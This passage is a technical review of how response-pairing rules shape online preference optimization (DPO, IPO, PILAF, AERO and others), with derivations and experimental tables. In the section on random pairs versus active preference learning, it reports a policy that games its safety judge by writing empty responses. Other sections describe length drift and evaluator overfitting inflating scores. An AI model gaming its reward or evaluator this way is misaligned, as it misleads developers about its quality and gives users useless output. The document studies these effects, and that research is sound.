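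Changing the pairing rule could have the same effect. If the starting model often writes response 3 and the current policy rarely does, drawing the second response in each pair from the starting model instead of the policy could reverse the ranking of responses 1 and 2.

Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal with survey data. They estimated rewards from 5,101 people's answers to a question about buying an electric car, grouped by political leaning. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability from some answers to others changed which answer had the highest Borda count. They also proved that anonymous comparisons cannot identify the average reward. Knowing that two labels come from the same annotator allows a partial correction.

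Preferences can also violate Bradley–Terry without any disagreement between types. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this mainly for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that optimizes win probabilities directly. They construct preferences without cycles for which the choice of sampler can put the best response anywhere in the learned ranking except last. IPO gets the order right with any sampler if the chance of winning always grows with the distance between two responses in the true ranking, as it does under Bradley–Terry.

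The sampler can still affect how concentrated IPO's policy becomes. If a few good responses compete with one another and easily beat many poor ones, sampling the good responses more often widens the gaps that IPO learns among them. Chen, He and colleagues show a related effect for DPO, but it disappears when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

What a policy with limited capacity learns depends on the pairing, even when the judge follows Bradley–Terry exactly. Suppose that in the four-response example the policy can only represent rewards that rise by equal steps from response 1 to response 4. It can't fit the true rewards, because the last step is 0.1 and the others are 0.5. DPO then learns the step size that best fits the pairs it sees.

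With pairs from the starting model, which mostly compare responses 1 and 2, the fitted step is 0.48, and the policy writes response 4 in 42% of cases. With pairs from π*, the step is 0.39 and the share is 28%. Both shares are above the optimal 15%, but pairs from π* reduce the shortfall from 0.054 to 0.024, because sampling near the optimal policy makes the model accurate on the responses the policy will write.

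A language model has far more parameters than this, but its responses share them. When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair, the winner and a response similar in meaning to it became more likely, and the loser became less likely. When they took a step on many pairs at once, many winners became less likely. The effect of a pair on other responses therefore depends on which other pairs are in the data.

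### Feedback loops when the sampler follows the policy

Chen, He and colleagues model iterative training with two parameters, ω and ρ. The first, ω, is the share of the sampling distribution that comes from the current policy, and the rest comes from a fixed source. The second, ρ, sets the reference policy in the KL penalty, which is proportional to π_t^ρ·π_ref^(1−ρ), where π_t is the current policy and π_ref is the starting model. At ρ = 0 the reference is always the starting model, and at ρ = 1 each round uses the latest policy. They assume that labels are unlimited and that each round trains to completion on that round's data alone.

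A loop can go wrong when preferences are circular. Suppose response 1 usually beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3, and response 3 beats response 1. If the current policy writes response 1 too often, response 3 wins most of its comparisons, so the next policy writes more of response 3. That shift favours response 2, and then response 1 again.

If each response beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, and the starting model and the fixed source are both uniform, DPO fails to settle when

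ρ² + (16/3)·(aω/β)² ≥ 1.

With a fixed reference, full on-policy sampling and β = 0.1, a win probability of just over 54% is enough to cause oscillation. If half of the sampling distribution comes from the fixed source, the threshold rises to about 59%. With ρ = 1, any cycle, however weak, causes oscillation. IPO has the same kind of condition, but when the reference is fixed, its limit on *a* is four times as high.

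Xiong and colleagues' protocol should be more stable than this model because it keeps the reference policy fixed, and each new policy supplies a smaller share of the accumulated pairs than the one before.

When preferences have a clear ranking, the policy can lose its variety. For DPO under Bradley–Terry, this happens because each round adds r/β to the log-probabilities of the reference, whatever the sampler. For ρ below 1, the policy converges to the optimum for a KL weight of (1 − ρ)β, so ρ = 0.5 has the same effect as halving β. At ρ = 1, the effective weight after t rounds is β/t, and the policy converges to a single response. In the four-response example, response 4 reaches 65% after five rounds and 93% after ten, although 15% is optimal for the β the developer chose.

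The moving reference, not on-policy sampling, therefore causes this collapse. For IPO, the sampler also contributes. The bound of Chen, He and colleagues allows the policy to become more concentrated as ω/(β(1 − ρ)) grows.

They test the IPO version on preference tables built from human ratings in Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset. Each table covers four responses to one prompt. For each pair, they pick a rating attribute at random and convert the difference in scores into a win probability, which sometimes produces cycles. They simulate 3,000 rounds, without a language model, on 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 with a clear ranking. Oscillation increases with ρ and ω/β on the tables with cycles, and the final policies become less varied on those with a clear ranking. Picking attributes at random makes cycles more likely, so the 118 cases don't indicate how often real annotators produce them.

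Response length can also change from round to round. When Xiong and colleagues paired the greedy policy with the starting model, the average length rose from 161 after the first round to 243 after the second and 263 after the third, with most of the growth in the second round. But methods that collected no new labels also produced long responses, averaging 275 for one-step rejection sampling and 240 for the multi-step version, so the online pairs can't fully explain the length.

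Pairing with the starting model may still make the problem harder to correct. As the greedy policy improves and its responses grow longer, most pairs compare a longer, better response with a shorter, worse one. The labels then do little to show whether the judge is rewarding quality or length. Pairs of responses from the current policy should make it easier to distinguish quality from length, since the longer response is not systematically better.

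The drift can inflate benchmark scores. The 7-billion-parameter model that Xiong and colleagues trained had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 30.5% before correction for length and 24.2% after.

### Sampling to speed up gradient descent

If the pairing affects only the speed of learning, one can look for the sampler that makes gradient descent fastest. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) do this in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* for a small set of K responses, each with its own parameter. They assume the learner can compute the exact gradient of the DPO loss, as if it had unlimited labels at every step.

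Let g be the true reward gap of a pair and ĝ the gap implied by the policy. The pair's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its sampling probability times

σ(g) − σ(ĝ) ≈ p(1 − p)·(g − ĝ).

Under uniform sampling, errors on lopsided pairs shrink more slowly because p(1 − p) is smaller for them, so no single step size removes all the errors at once. If the sampler instead chooses each pair with probability proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), this factor cancels, and one step of the right size reduces each error to a remainder proportional to the square of that error.

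The identity

1/(p(1 − p)) = 2 + e^g + e^(−g)

shows how to sample this way. Part of the time, the sampler draws both responses uniformly. The rest of the time, it draws one response with probability proportional to e^r and the other with probability proportional to e^(−r). Since the true reward r is unknown, Shi and colleagues substitute the policy's implied reward, β·log(π/π_ref). The two tilted distributions are then proportional to (π/π_ref)^β and (π_ref/π)^β. One favours responses that training has made more likely, and the other favours those it has made less likely.

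With rewards between 0 and 1, uniform sampling reduces the largest error in a reward gap to at most 0.588^T after T steps, which is linear convergence. Shi and colleagues construct a three-response problem in which uniform sampling cannot converge faster than linearly. The tilted mixture converges quadratically, reducing the error to at most 0.611^(2^T − 1).

| Steps | Bound for uniform sampling | Bound for the tilted mixture |
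|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0000002 |

The improvement comes from a small change in the data. With rewards between 0 and 1, a lopsided pair gets at most 27% more weight than an even pair. That is enough to give the loss the same curvature in every direction, so an ordinary gradient step has the same effect as a step of Newton's method. A learner could get the same result by sampling uniformly and giving lopsided pairs more weight in the loss.

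The theorem concerns gradient steps, so it doesn't imply that tilting reduces the number of labels. With noisy gradients, Shi and colleagues prove only that the tilted samplers quickly reach an error of about 14 times the noise level, if the noise is small. For the sampler based on implied rewards, they must also discard some pairs whose implied gap is larger than 1. They give no matching lower bound for uniform sampling, so the proven advantage is limited to exact gradients. They also acknowledge that their analysis leaves out exploration, which matters when there are too many responses to sample uniformly.

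### How the earlier rules fit this scheme

A language model cannot sample uniformly from all texts, so Shi and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with a base distribution that depends on the policy. They then interpret earlier pairing rules as tilted samplers with different bases.

Pairing the greedy policy π with the starting model π_ref corresponds to a base halfway between the two, proportional to π^β·π_ref^β. Multiplying this base by (π/π_ref)^β gives π^(2β), and multiplying it by the inverse gives π_ref^(2β). Sampling from these at a temperature of 2β recovers π and π_ref. Pairing the best of n responses with the worst uses the policy itself as the base and tilts it by the reward r, because the best response roughly follows π·exp(r/β) and the worst roughly follows π·exp(−r/β).

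Both rules leave out the untilted pairs. Shi and colleagues attribute this to how earlier work labelled the data. It always counted the response with the higher reward-model score as the winner, as if every reward gap were infinite, and in that case the mixture formula gives untilted pairs no weight. In their simulations with 20 responses, the tilted pairs contributed more than the untilted ones but did not give a stable advantage alone.

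The scheme gives little guidance on which base to use. It puts two samples from the starting model and two samples from the current policy in the same category, since neither rule tilts its base. Yet the four-response example needs 9,570 labels with one base and 1,330 with the other. Shi and colleagues note that the choice of base isn't unique.

Their own sampler for language models uses the current policy, π, as the base. The untilted pairs are two ordinary samples from π, and the tilted pairs come from distributions proportional to π^(3/2)·π_ref^(−1/2) and π^(1/2)·π_ref^(1/2), where π_ref is the starting model. The sampler approximates these distributions by combining the two models' logits (the scores for each possible next token).

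They trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on safety prompts and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on general prompts, each for three rounds. The table gives win rates against the starting model on test prompts, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Pairs | Safety prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the starting model | 73.3% ± 0.5 | 79.0% ± 0.9 |
| Two from the current policy | 78.3% ± 0.2 | 83.5% ± 0.9 |
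| Current policy and starting model | 78.7% ± 0.2 | 82.1% ± 1.3 |
| Tilted mixture | 80.7% ± 0.8 | 84.4% ± 1.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from sampling the current policy, with or without tilting. Tilting adds about 2 points on the safety prompts, and on the general prompts the difference is within the variation between runs. The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results. Its labels were win probabilities instead of single votes, which removes the noise of a human label.

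The experiments also depart from the theory in how they mix the pairs. According to the formula, 96% of the safety pairs and 61% of the general pairs should be tilted, but the actual shares were 70% and 100%.

### PILAF

Feng and colleagues arrive at almost the same sampler from a different starting point. They ask which pairs would make a DPO update move the policy in the direction that increases J fastest. The gradient of J is proportional to the average of

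(g − ĝ)·(∇r̂(x, y) − ∇r̂(x, y′))

over pairs of independent samples from the current policy, where r̂ is the implied reward. The DPO update has the same form, except that σ(g) − σ(ĝ) takes the place of g − ĝ. As before, the difference is a factor of about p(1 − p), and sampling pairs in proportion to π(y|x)·π(y′|x)/(p(1 − p)) cancels it. The two directions then agree up to a second-order error.

Their theoretical sampler therefore alternates between two ordinary samples from π and a tilted pair from π·exp(r̂) and π·exp(−r̂), normalized. The practical version, PILAF, uses each kind of pair half the time. For a tilted pair it generates tokens with the combined logits

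(1 + β)·h − β·h_ref and (1 − β)·h + β·h_ref,

where h and h_ref are the logits of the current policy and the starting model. One response moves slightly further from the starting model than the policy has, and the other moves slightly back towards it. At β = 0.1 the weights on h_ref are −0.1 and 0.1, compared with −0.5 and 0.5 in the sampler of Shi and colleagues. PILAF takes about one and a half times as much computation per pair as ordinary sampling, because a tilted response requires running both models.

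Feng and colleagues also prove that, with many labels, the theoretical sampler makes the estimation errors smallest in the directions to which J is most sensitive. The shortfall then shrinks as d/n for d parameters and n labels. This guarantee does not rule out a simpler sampler doing as well. In the four-response example, the theoretical sampler needs 1,290 labels at the optimum, only 3% to 4% fewer than drawing both responses from π* requires.

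The theoretical sampler can waste labels when rewards vary widely. If the implied rewards of the policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the sampler uses tilted pairs for a fraction e^(s²)/(1 + e^(s²)) of the prompts, and the average implied gap in those pairs is 2s². At s = 1, the fraction is 73% and the gap is 2. At s = 3, more than 99.9% of the pairs are tilted and their average gap is 18, so their labels are nearly certain in advance. PILAF's fixed half-and-half mixture limits this waste to half of the labels.

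Feng and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. In the iterative runs, they collected a whole round of pairs at a time. They compared the rules only in the second round, because in the first round the policy equals the starting model and PILAF reduces to ordinary sampling. In the online runs, they collected new pairs at every training step. All runs used β = 0.1.

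| Pairs | Iterative: reward | Iterative: KL | Iterative: J | Online: reward | Online: KL | Online: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8 | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| Current policy and starting model | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.5 | −8.07 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

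(For the online run with the starting model, the paper prints a J of −8.96, but its reward and divergence imply −8.07.)

PILAF had the highest J in both settings. In the iterative runs, it matched the other methods' final rewards after about 40% less training. Most of its advantage over ordinary sampling came from staying closer to the starting model. In the online runs, its J was 0.69 higher, and reward accounted for only 0.08 of that difference. When Feng and colleagues started from a model that had overfitted an old dataset, ordinary sampling quickly moved it away from the starting model with little further gain in reward. PILAF ended with a higher reward and a much smaller divergence.

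The best-versus-worst run ranked responses by the policy's own implied reward, because the judge could only compare two responses at a time. A separate reward model might have ranked them better. The run with the starting model also used XPO's optimistic loss, so its results don't isolate the effect of the pairing. The same judge supplied the labels and evaluated all the models, and the results include no estimate of the variation between runs.

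The size of PILAF's advantage is hard to explain by better coverage alone, because the tilt has so little effect in the four-response example. Implied rewards may vary much more among a language model's responses than in that example. Alternatively, the response drawn back towards the starting model may help keep the policy from drifting. A run that paired an ordinary sample with only that response would help separate the two explanations.

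## Experiments that compare pairing rules on the same label budget

Few experiments on language models change only the pairing rule, so it is hard to tell whether one way of choosing the two responses beats another. Tests of optimism bonuses change the training loss, and the simulations of greedy sampling kept the same partner throughout.

### What a fair test holds fixed

Five things have to match between the runs.

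- The prompts. A rule that also picks which prompts to label may gain from the prompts and not from the pairs.
- The starting model.
- The number of labels.
- The computation spent on generating responses. Two responses drawn at random from sixteen have the same distribution as two fresh samples, so a baseline that generates only two gets equally good labels. The comparison becomes unfair if the other method also trains on its spare responses.
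- The update rule, including any training on labels that a model supplies for free.

The choice of evaluator also affects the comparison. If the same judge labels the pairs and measures the win rate, a pairing rule can score well by training the policy to match that judge's preferences, including its mistakes.

### Random pairs against active preference learning

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared random pairs with a version of active preference learning (APL). At each step, the current policy writes several candidate responses to every prompt in a batch. The random rule draws pairs of candidates uniformly. APL first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, which it estimates by how little probability the policy gives its own responses. Among those prompts, it then keeps the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward.

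Only the first stage of APL selects for uncertainty, and the second picks pairs that the policy already ranks confidently. The DPO loss weights a pair by the probability that the policy gave to the wrong outcome. If the policy's confidence p is justified, the average weight is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at an implied gap of 0 and only 0.21 at a gap of 2. APL therefore differs greatly from the explorer of Xiong and colleagues.

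The policies had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned each one on the preferred responses in its dataset and then ran 625 steps of online DPO, with three random seeds. The data came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness sets and from UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. The judges were a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one trained for safety (Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5.

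The table gives selected results. Win rates are against the fine-tuned starting model, and the last two columns show the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, in points.

| Data, judge and policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, APL | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% ± 1.2 | 66.4% ± 1.0 | +0.5 ± 0.3 | +0.7 ± 0.2 |
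| Harmlessness, Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% ± 2.8 | 72.7% ± 2.2 | +0.2 ± 0.1 | −0.8 ± 0.4 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9% ± 32.3 | 97.4% ± 0.4 | −12.4 ± 14.1 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% ± 0.1 | 49.0% ± 0.9 | +0.1 ± 0.1 | +0.1 ± 0.0 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% ± 2.0 | 43.9% ± 34.1 | +1.1 ± 0.6 | −9.4 ± 18.9 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6% ± 22.4 | 61.5% ± 7.0 | −9.4 ± 15.8 | −9.5 ± 14.6 |

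Across harmlessness and UltraFeedback, random pairs had the higher win rate in 12 of 21 combinations of judge and policy. With a GPT-5 judge, they won all six combinations, by 3 to 19 points. On UltraFeedback with GPT-5 judges, APL's win rates were between 49% and 52%, so it hardly improved on the starting model.

The very large spreads come from runs that collapsed. An average loss of 9 points with a spread of 16 is about what three runs would give if one lost nearly 30 points and the others lost nothing. Oh and colleagues tracked one such collapse in a Gemma-2B policy trained with the Beaver judge. Its average response shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 steps, and by step 500 every sampled response was empty. Its win rate was then above 70%, because the safety judge rated empty responses above the ones they were compared with.

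On harmlessness, APL avoided most of these collapses, and Oh and colleagues suggest that it may reduce variance when training is fragile. Their UltraFeedback results weaken this idea, because APL collapsed there with Llama-3.2-3B and the DeBERTa judge, while random pairs did not. Each setting had only three seeds, so one unlucky run can change which rule looks safer.

Oh and colleagues give two reasons why random pairs remain competitive. First, candidates from the current policy are the kind of text that training has to improve, so almost any pair is useful. Second, pretraining has taught these models so much that preference training mainly adjusts their style, which leaves little for clever selection to add. The experiments don't test either reason directly, and neither explains why APL did *worse* under the GPT-5 judges. That might be because APL concentrated on a few high-entropy prompts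 and on pairs with a settled ranking.

The study matches the starting model, the labels and the update rule, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pairing because APL also chooses the prompts. A cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with APL and 9 seconds with random pairs. That imbalance favours APL, which makes the negative result more convincing. The study tested only one active rule and no policy above 7 billion parameters.

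### Choosing the most informative pair of sixteen

Asghari and colleagues report a far more favourable result. Their best method matched offline RLHF trained on more than 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. All four methods they compared started from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and used the same pool of 200,000 prompts.

| Method | The pair that the judge sees | When the policy changes |
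|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two samples from the starting model | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Two samples from the latest retrained policy | Every 25,600 labels, retraining from the starting model |
| Online | Two of sixteen samples from the current policy, at random | Every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The pair of those sixteen whose outcome is most uncertain | Every 64 labels |

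For the last method, they attach 100 small networks to the reward model, which adds under 5% to its size. Each network predicts the chance that one response beats the other, and the rule selects the pair for which these predictions have the highest variance. When the predictions differ only a little, this variance is roughly (p(1 − p))² times the variance of the predicted reward gap, where p is the predicted chance of winning. The rule therefore avoids pairs with a clear favorite, because even large differences in the predicted reward gap hardly change p for those pairs.

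One of their examples asks for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." If 14 of the 16 responses meant positive and 2 meant neutral, a random pair would contain both answers only 23% of the time, whereas the selected pair could always contain both.

The tenfold saving comes from several changes combined. Besides replacing the offline method's old responses with fresh ones, the online methods train on the reward model's best-versus-worst pairs and add a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge", to every training signal. Without the nudge, the win rate rose for a while and then fell sharply.

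The difference between the online and information-directed methods measures the gain from choosing the pair. Both methods generate sixteen responses and update the policy in the same way. The information-directed method also has a nonlinear final layer in its reward model, but this layer alone did not help the other methods. The comparison is therefore close to a fair test by all five criteria. Asghari and colleagues plot the periodic and online methods but don't state how many labels each needs to reach the same win rate, so the stated factor of ten measures the online training and the pair selection together.

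They also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but they got that number by extending fitted curves well past the 200,000 prompts they had, so it is much less certain than the tenfold saving. In every run, they measured the win rate with the same reward model that simulated the raters.

### An exploiting anchor with an uncertain challenger

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest test of pairing an exploiting response with an exploring one. It compares three pairing rules within one training system, where the current policy generates a set of candidate responses and an ensemble of reward models scores them.

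- Pure uncertainty takes the pair whose reward gap varies most across the ensemble.
- Double Thompson sampling picks a random member of the ensemble and takes its favourite candidate, then repeats this until it has a different second response.
- Anchor and challenger takes the first response by Thompson sampling, then adds the candidate whose comparison with it is most uncertain.

The third rule resembles the explorer of Xiong and colleagues, but the rule's anchor also explores a little because it depends on a random member of the ensemble.

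Double Thompson sampling collected the best responses during training, and pure uncertainty collected the worst. Anchor and challenger produced the best trained policy, followed by pure uncertainty and then double Thompson sampling. A service that shows both responses to its users would therefore prefer double Thompson sampling, while a developer who pays raters would prefer anchor and challenger. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policy learns less from two similarly good responses, partly because they produce smaller gradients.

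This comparison meets the criteria well, but it covers only one summarization task, judged by a deterministic reward model. Liu and colleagues also compared complete methods on models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. APL needed far fewer labels than ordinary online DPO at 1 billion parameters but had almost no advantage at 6.9 billion. XPO helped slightly at the smallest size and fell behind at the larger ones.

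The paper's own method, SEA, uses anchor-and-challenger pairing and led at every model size, with two to five times fewer labels than ordinary online DPO. SEA also trains the policy on labels from its ensemble. Removing that training eliminated part of its advantage at 1 billion parameters, though the active version still beat random sampling.

### Sending only disputed prompts to the judge

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) keeps the anchor and challenger and also selects which prompts to send to the costly judge. The judge labels every prompt during a short initial phase, and the selection then applies to each batch.

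1. The policy writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts.
2. An ensemble of 20 reward models votes for the best response to each prompt. The entropy of the votes measures disagreement. It is 0 if all 20 agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two responses.
3. A standard thresholding method divides the batch into prompts with high and low disagreement.
4. For a high-disagreement prompt, the judge labels the anchor and the challenger.
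5. For a low-disagreement prompt, the ensemble itself labels the pair whose winner it predicts most confidently.

The policy trains on both kinds of label, while the ensemble trains only on the judge's labels. AERO also discards pairs for which the reward models' average prediction is close to even, with a win probability p of roughly 29% to 71%. This seems odd in terms of Fisher information, since p(1 − p) is largest for those pairs. Removing the filter made only a small difference.

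The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores at the end of training, with the number of judge labels in parentheses. The scores come from a judge that was not used in training. COPO is the count-based optimism method, adapted to this setting.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.1% | 8.1% | 29.7% |
| Online DPO, two random samples | 12.9% (64,000) | 8.8% (64,000) | 40.5% (38,400) |
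| COPO | 12.5% (64,000) | 11.1% (64,000) | 38.9% (38,400) |
| SEA | 14.2% (45,300) | 11.5% (45,300) | 44.4% (27,300) |
| AERO | 15.3% (31,500) | 11.7% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and scored at least as well. Both methods generate the same number of responses, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The comparison with online DPO is unfair because AERO generated ten times as many responses and used more than twice the GPU time on the 1-billion-parameter model. On Arena-Hard, the 8-billion-parameter models scored about the same, with AERO at 17.2%, online DPO at 17.7% and the starting model at 17.0%.

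Singhal and colleagues also ran a control that sent the same share of prompts to the judge but chose them at random. AERO did better at every shared label count, and its overall curve was higher in all three pairs of runs. This is good evidence for choosing the *prompts* by disagreement. However, every ablation still paired the anchor with the challenger for the judge, so the study doesn't show how much the choice of pair contributed.

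A further test suggests that the number of judge labels did little to limit performance. When 15% of prompts went to the judge, the policy won 66.2% of comparisons with its starting model after 10,400 labels. Raising the share to 65% gave a win rate of 66.8% after 39,800 labels. Each figure comes from one run. Most of the training in the 15% run used the ensemble's own labels, which agreed with the judge 76% of the time in a separate check. The ensemble is built on PairRM, which had already been trained on preference data, so it didn't have to learn the judge's preferences from scratch.

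### Nine rules on the same candidates

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared more rules than anyone else, but their responses came from 30 other models, not from the policy in training. Each model wrote one response per prompt, and every rule chose its pairs from those 30 responses. A large language model judged the responses. Melikidze and colleagues then used each set of pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

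The table gives gains in points over the untrained model, and the policy gains are averages over four benchmarks. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences as noise if they are below 0.8 points for policies or 2 points for reward models.

| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Best of four and a random one of the rest | 4 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
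| Most uncertain outcome | 2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Safest favourite and its toughest rival | 2 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| Thompson sampling for the best and for the worst | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest gap under optimistic error bars | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Judge's best and worst of 30 | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| A large Qwen model against a small one | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

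The three rules from the dueling-bandit literature trained worse policies than random pairs. Rules that select pairs with a large quality gap did far better, including the two that estimate the gap with an ensemble and send only two responses to the judge. Melikidze and colleagues found that two of the bandit rules, double Thompson sampling and pairing the favourite with its toughest rival, often compare two strong answers. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that pairs with a small gap make poor training data.

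These numbers may exaggerate the effect of a large gap in online training because other models wrote the winning responses, as in the experiments of Pan and colleagues. Much of the policy gain also came from AlpacaEval 2, where Thompson sampling for the best and worst gained 25.9 points and random pairs gained 7.7. Random pairs and double Thompson sampling did much better when Melikidze and colleagues replaced the DPO loss with IPO or SimPO, provided the dataset was large.

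### Why the results differ

One possible cause is the quality of the uncertainty estimate. The version of APL that Oh and colleagues tested uses the policy's own probabilities, which don't measure what remains uncertain given the labels. The other studies train an ensemble to measure this. But Melikidze and colleagues also used an ensemble, and training on the pairs it was most uncertain about still produced a poor policy, so the quality of the estimate can't be the only cause.

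Whether the labels train a reward model or train the policy directly may matter more. In Asghari and colleagues' system, each label improves a reward model, which then supplies other pairs for training the policy. Under plain DPO, the policy learns only from the labelled pairs. The last table fits this explanation, since the most uncertain pairs did worse than random ones for the policy but about as well or slightly better for the reward model. Asghari and colleagues also found that their methods without a reward model were not competitive. A direct test would run the same uncertainty rule with and without a reward model between the labels and the policy.

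Differences in how much the starting models could still improve could also explain some of the disagreement. If a model already writes good answers to nearly every prompt, it learns the same small adjustments from most pairs. The shrinking advantage of APL in larger models fits this explanation. But model size alone doesn't reliably predict the gains, since Asghari and colleagues found large ones with a 9-billion-parameter model. That model may have had more left to learn because the prompts included mathematics and coding and the simulated rater was a much larger model.

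Using the same judge to label the training data and evaluate the results favours methods that learn the judge quickly. The blank responses are an extreme case, and AERO's results on Arena-Hard may be a milder one. Asghari and colleagues report no outside evaluation, so their result shows a tenfold reduction in the labels needed to learn their simulated rater.

Simulated labels can also be less noisy than human ones. Singhal and colleagues always label the response with the higher reward-model score as preferred, however small the difference, whereas a person's choice between two responses of similar quality is nearly random. Rules that seek out close comparisons should therefore look better with these labels than with human ones. Asghari and colleagues avoid this by drawing each label at random according to its Bradley–Terry probability, but their simulation still leaves out cyclic preferences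 and fatigue.

### Human labels and missing comparisons

None of the five studies collected human labels during training. Tests that involve human data tend to select from existing comparisons. For example, *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) divides a budget between human labels and cheaper model labels on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. Its selection rule had lower average regret than one of its main baselines at all 15 budget combinations, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero at 12 of them. The advantage shrank as the number of model labels grew.

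*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects pairs from Anthropic's dataset to train a reward model, which then picks the best of eight responses. Its selection rule beat selective sampling by the largest margin, and beat a design that maximizes the determinant of the information matrix by a smaller margin. Neither paper trains a policy that generates the next round's responses, so neither tests online pairing.

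Several obvious comparisons between pairing rules do not appear to have been run as controlled tests on language models. Xiong and colleagues ran only Option I of their algorithm, so the starting model has never been compared with their exact exploring policy as a partner. It has also not been compared with a challenger chosen by an ensemble. No one has compared SE-POPO's partner, which improves in stages, with a fixed partner under the same loss, or compared pairs of checkpoints with any of these rules.

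The most useful missing test would compare sending the judge the best and worst responses with sending it the most uncertain pair, with both pairs chosen from the same samples of the current policy. Asghari and colleagues already generate and score sixteen responses per prompt, so they would need only one more run.
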